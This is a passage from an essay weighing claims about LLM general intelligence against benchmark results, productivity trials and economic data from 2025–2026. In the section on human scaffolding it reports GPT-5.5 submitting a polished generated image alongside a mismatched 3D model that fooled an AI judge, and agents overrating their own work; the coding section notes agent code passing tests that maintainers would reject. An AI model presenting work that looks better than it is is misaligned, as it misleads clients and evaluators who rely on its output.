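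The response is right that only a minority of these firms reported meaningful returns. But that doesn't show the models were incapable, since a company can also fail to profit from a capable employee. The report's explanation of the failures supports the response better, because it attributes them to tools that don't retain feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because of the same weakness.

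### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them through freelance platforms. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI agent gets the original brief and files for a project and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. According to Scale Labs, the evaluators agree about 94% of the time. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private, which makes contamination unlikely.

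| When | System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures are from Anthropic's launch comparison, as reported by Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

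This test supported the response far better than the studies the response cited. When the response appeared, models that could win olympiad medals were failing at least 95% of these projects. Nine months later, the best model completed about 99 of the 240 projects. "Only a small fraction" is therefore out of date for this kind of work, although the best model still fails most of them.

Better harnesses account for some of the rise. In the July tests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a bigger budget than in 2025. A second AI agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it. But Opus 4.8 had the same kind of set-up as Fable 5, apart from a smaller budget to match its lower prices, and completed half as many projects. The improvement between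 those two must be largely due to the model.

A score of 100% would be a strange requirement for general intelligence. The projects span 23 categories of work, and hardly anyone is a professional animator, architect and sound engineer. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their standard combines many people's specialised skills. If the categories were equally large, a freelancer who had mastered two of them would complete about 9% of the projects. The agents of October 2025 did worse than that freelancer would, and Fable 5.2 does much better than any one person is likely to.

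That favours Chen and colleagues, who say that general intelligence doesn't require universal mastery. But a good freelancer also turns down jobs they can't do well. Clients can expect a usable floor plan from an architect nearly every time, but if they give Fable 5.2 a random project from the list, the result will more often than not be unusable.

### Office work and its context

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, produced much higher scores from the start. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations and include preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the person in about 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December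 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The best models scored about 48% on GDPval but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though the two benchmarks appeared within weeks of each other. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing and searching the web, whereas their Remote Labor Index covers whole projects, many involving video, sound or 3D models. Supporters of the response could fairly cite this gap as an example of a high score that doesn't carry over to other work. Critics could use GDPval to show that LLMs were already doing a good deal of professional work when the response appeared.

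Neither test requires the system to work out what the job is. Brand and Burnham reviewed both in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), along with APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. They expected systems with higher scores to be more useful, but thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession. The best score on APEX-Agents was 24% in January 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a revised version.

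Epoch AI tried to include the missing context by testing models on its staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI several tasks from his job, and it failed them all. By October, Epoch had a larger test in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather background information and use tools as an employee would. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the marking criteria on average.

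That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. An article with accurate data and a clear chart but a mistaken conclusion might meet most of the criteria and still be unpublishable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also tested the newer models and found that none of the six in that round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, but they provide the best recent evidence for the response's view that models can do well on tests and still fall short at work, because these two models had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of general capability.

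### Long tasks

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that LLMs "struggle with long-horizon reasoning". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had been measuring something close to this since March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI agents. For each model they fitted a curve relating success to the time a person needs:

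P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^b]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model can have a long horizon and still be unreliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, but it succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a b of roughly 1. If the curve still held at very high success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

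METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, the month of the response, METR initially estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. The uncertainty range was wide, from 6 hours (most of a working day) to 98 hours, because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

AI systems have improved a lot since then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checked form in 30 hours. Hinchcliffe adds that the system consisted of roughly a thousand agents, so no single model had to keep track of everything. The response's claim about long tasks was already doubtful for software and formal mathematics in February, and it is now wrong for both.

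Results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that the models failed more because they lacked particular skills than because projects were long. The Center for AI Safety compared success with how long each project had taken a professional, and found that success didn't fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Fable 5 completed only about 38 projects, too few to rule out a modest decline in success with length.

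The failures of the first agents fit this explanation. Scale Labs found that 46% of the failed projects were of poor quality, with work that evaluators called childlike or amateurish. About 36% were incomplete, and 15% were inconsistent, as when a house's design changed from one view to the next. Some projects had more than one fault. Only the incomplete and inconsistent projects look like the work of a system that lost track of a long job.

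Unlike freelance briefs, though, many jobs change as the work goes on. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a December test in which 18 models worked through nine-hour simulated workdays, handling changing responsibilities and following an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the models completed fewer than 20%. Most models, then, still have serious difficulty with long tasks whose demands change. The best model completed most days, but an employee who failed on three days out of ten would soon lose their job.

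### Programmers with and without AI

METR also measured whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. In a trial in early 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

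The result shows how unreliable people's impressions of AI can be, including those of experts. It is weaker evidence about the models' general ability, since a newcomer to a project might also slow down someone who has worked on it for years.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten of the original developers were about 18% faster with AI, and a larger group of new recruits was about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought these figures were probably too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they didn't submit the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

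A third design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models released a few months apart. Nobody worked without AI, so the speed-up can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown.

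In a study METR published in March 2026, four open-source maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, reviewed 296 pieces of code that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

The reviewers were also strict with human-written code. When METR showed them such code without revealing that the same projects had already accepted it, they approved only 68% of it. The estimate of one half already adjusts for this strictness. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments. Even so, the study is good evidence for the response's third step, because the score measured whether the code worked, while the job also required code that other people could read and maintain.

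### Human scaffolding

The response says that LLMs "depend extensively on human scaffolding for task formulation, evaluation, and correction". The evidence now supports this claim for some of these kinds of help but not for others.

People still formulate the tasks, but their briefs no longer have to be very precise. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking the new model for "the most impressive thing" he could share with his readers, with hardly any further guidance. The model made a video with a twist ending, which he judged to be about as good as a human expert's. One example from an enthusiastic tester doesn't establish how often this works, but an employee who needed no more instruction than that would seem fairly independent. The Remote Labor Index is less informative on this point because its briefs were designed to contain everything necessary, and it excludes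 projects that involve talking to the client.

The response's claim about evaluation has held up best. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of the projects and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the problem, but an AI judge that couldn't use the software properly was likely to miss it. The judge was a poor guide to quality, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was still a fair guide to progress.

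An agent can now get some help correcting its work from another agent. The Center for AI Safety added an AI critic because the agents doing the work were too optimistic about it, and found that the criticism improved the results. No person intervened between the brief and the finished product. The Fable 5 completions in July therefore show that the two agents, taken as one system, can sometimes correct their own work well enough to satisfy a client.

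The claim of extensive dependence on people is therefore out of date for formulating many tasks and partly out of date for correcting them. In mid-2026, people still had to evaluate results wherever no automatic check existed. This matters in practice because someone who has to inspect every result carefully may save little time.

### Cost, habit and regulation

Quattrociocchi and colleagues find the poor returns "difficult to reconcile with claims of general intelligence". But companies may be slow to benefit for reasons unrelated to the technology's abilities.

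Cost is the clearest of these. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Anyone who judged robots' abilities by their effect on the economy would greatly underestimate them. LLMs are much cheaper to use, so the gap is presumably smaller for them, but their economic effect is still an unreliable measure of their abilities.

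Eloundou and colleagues came across the other two reasons while rating tasks. Their raters had trouble rating activities such as meetings and negotiations, where an LLM could help only if several people changed their habits. The raters also disagreed about decisions and counselling, where rules or customs call for human judgment. Eloundou and colleagues add that businesses usually need years to work out new procedures before they get the full benefit of a major technology.

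Unreliability can delay the benefit as well, even while ability is improving quickly. Suppose a client can hire a professional for $200, or first pay $50 for an AI agent's attempt and $30 to have someone check it. If the attempt fails, the client hires the professional anyway. With a success rate of p, the expected cost in dollars is

80 + 200 × (1 − p)

With Fable 5, which completes 15.8% of the projects, the client would pay $248 on average, more than for the professional alone. With Fable 5.2, which completes 41.3%, the client would pay $197, a saving of $3. The $50 and $30 are invented, but at these prices a model could improve from completing none of the projects to completing 40% of them without saving the client anything. Small returns in 2025 are therefore compatible with rapid progress. They are also compatible with the response's complaint about reliability, since the failures cost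 the client money in this example.

Low scores on the direct tests are much harder to attribute to anything other than ability. No habit or regulation prevented an agent from drawing a floor plan for the Remote Labor Index, and evaluators didn't reject its work for being expensive. The low scores of early 2026 were evidence that models lacked ability, and the higher scores since then are evidence that they have acquired some of it.

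Chen and colleagues dismiss the economic evidence because, as Johnson reports, they don't count profitability as part of intelligence. That is a good answer to the figures from Acemoglu and NANDA, since a translator who is out of work because her fees are too high is no less intelligent for it. But it doesn't address the complaints of clients, maintainers and Epoch staff who found the work itself inadequate. The essay requires strong performance in practical reasoning and creative tasks, and a person who rejects an amateurish floor plan is judging that performance, regardless of the plan's price.
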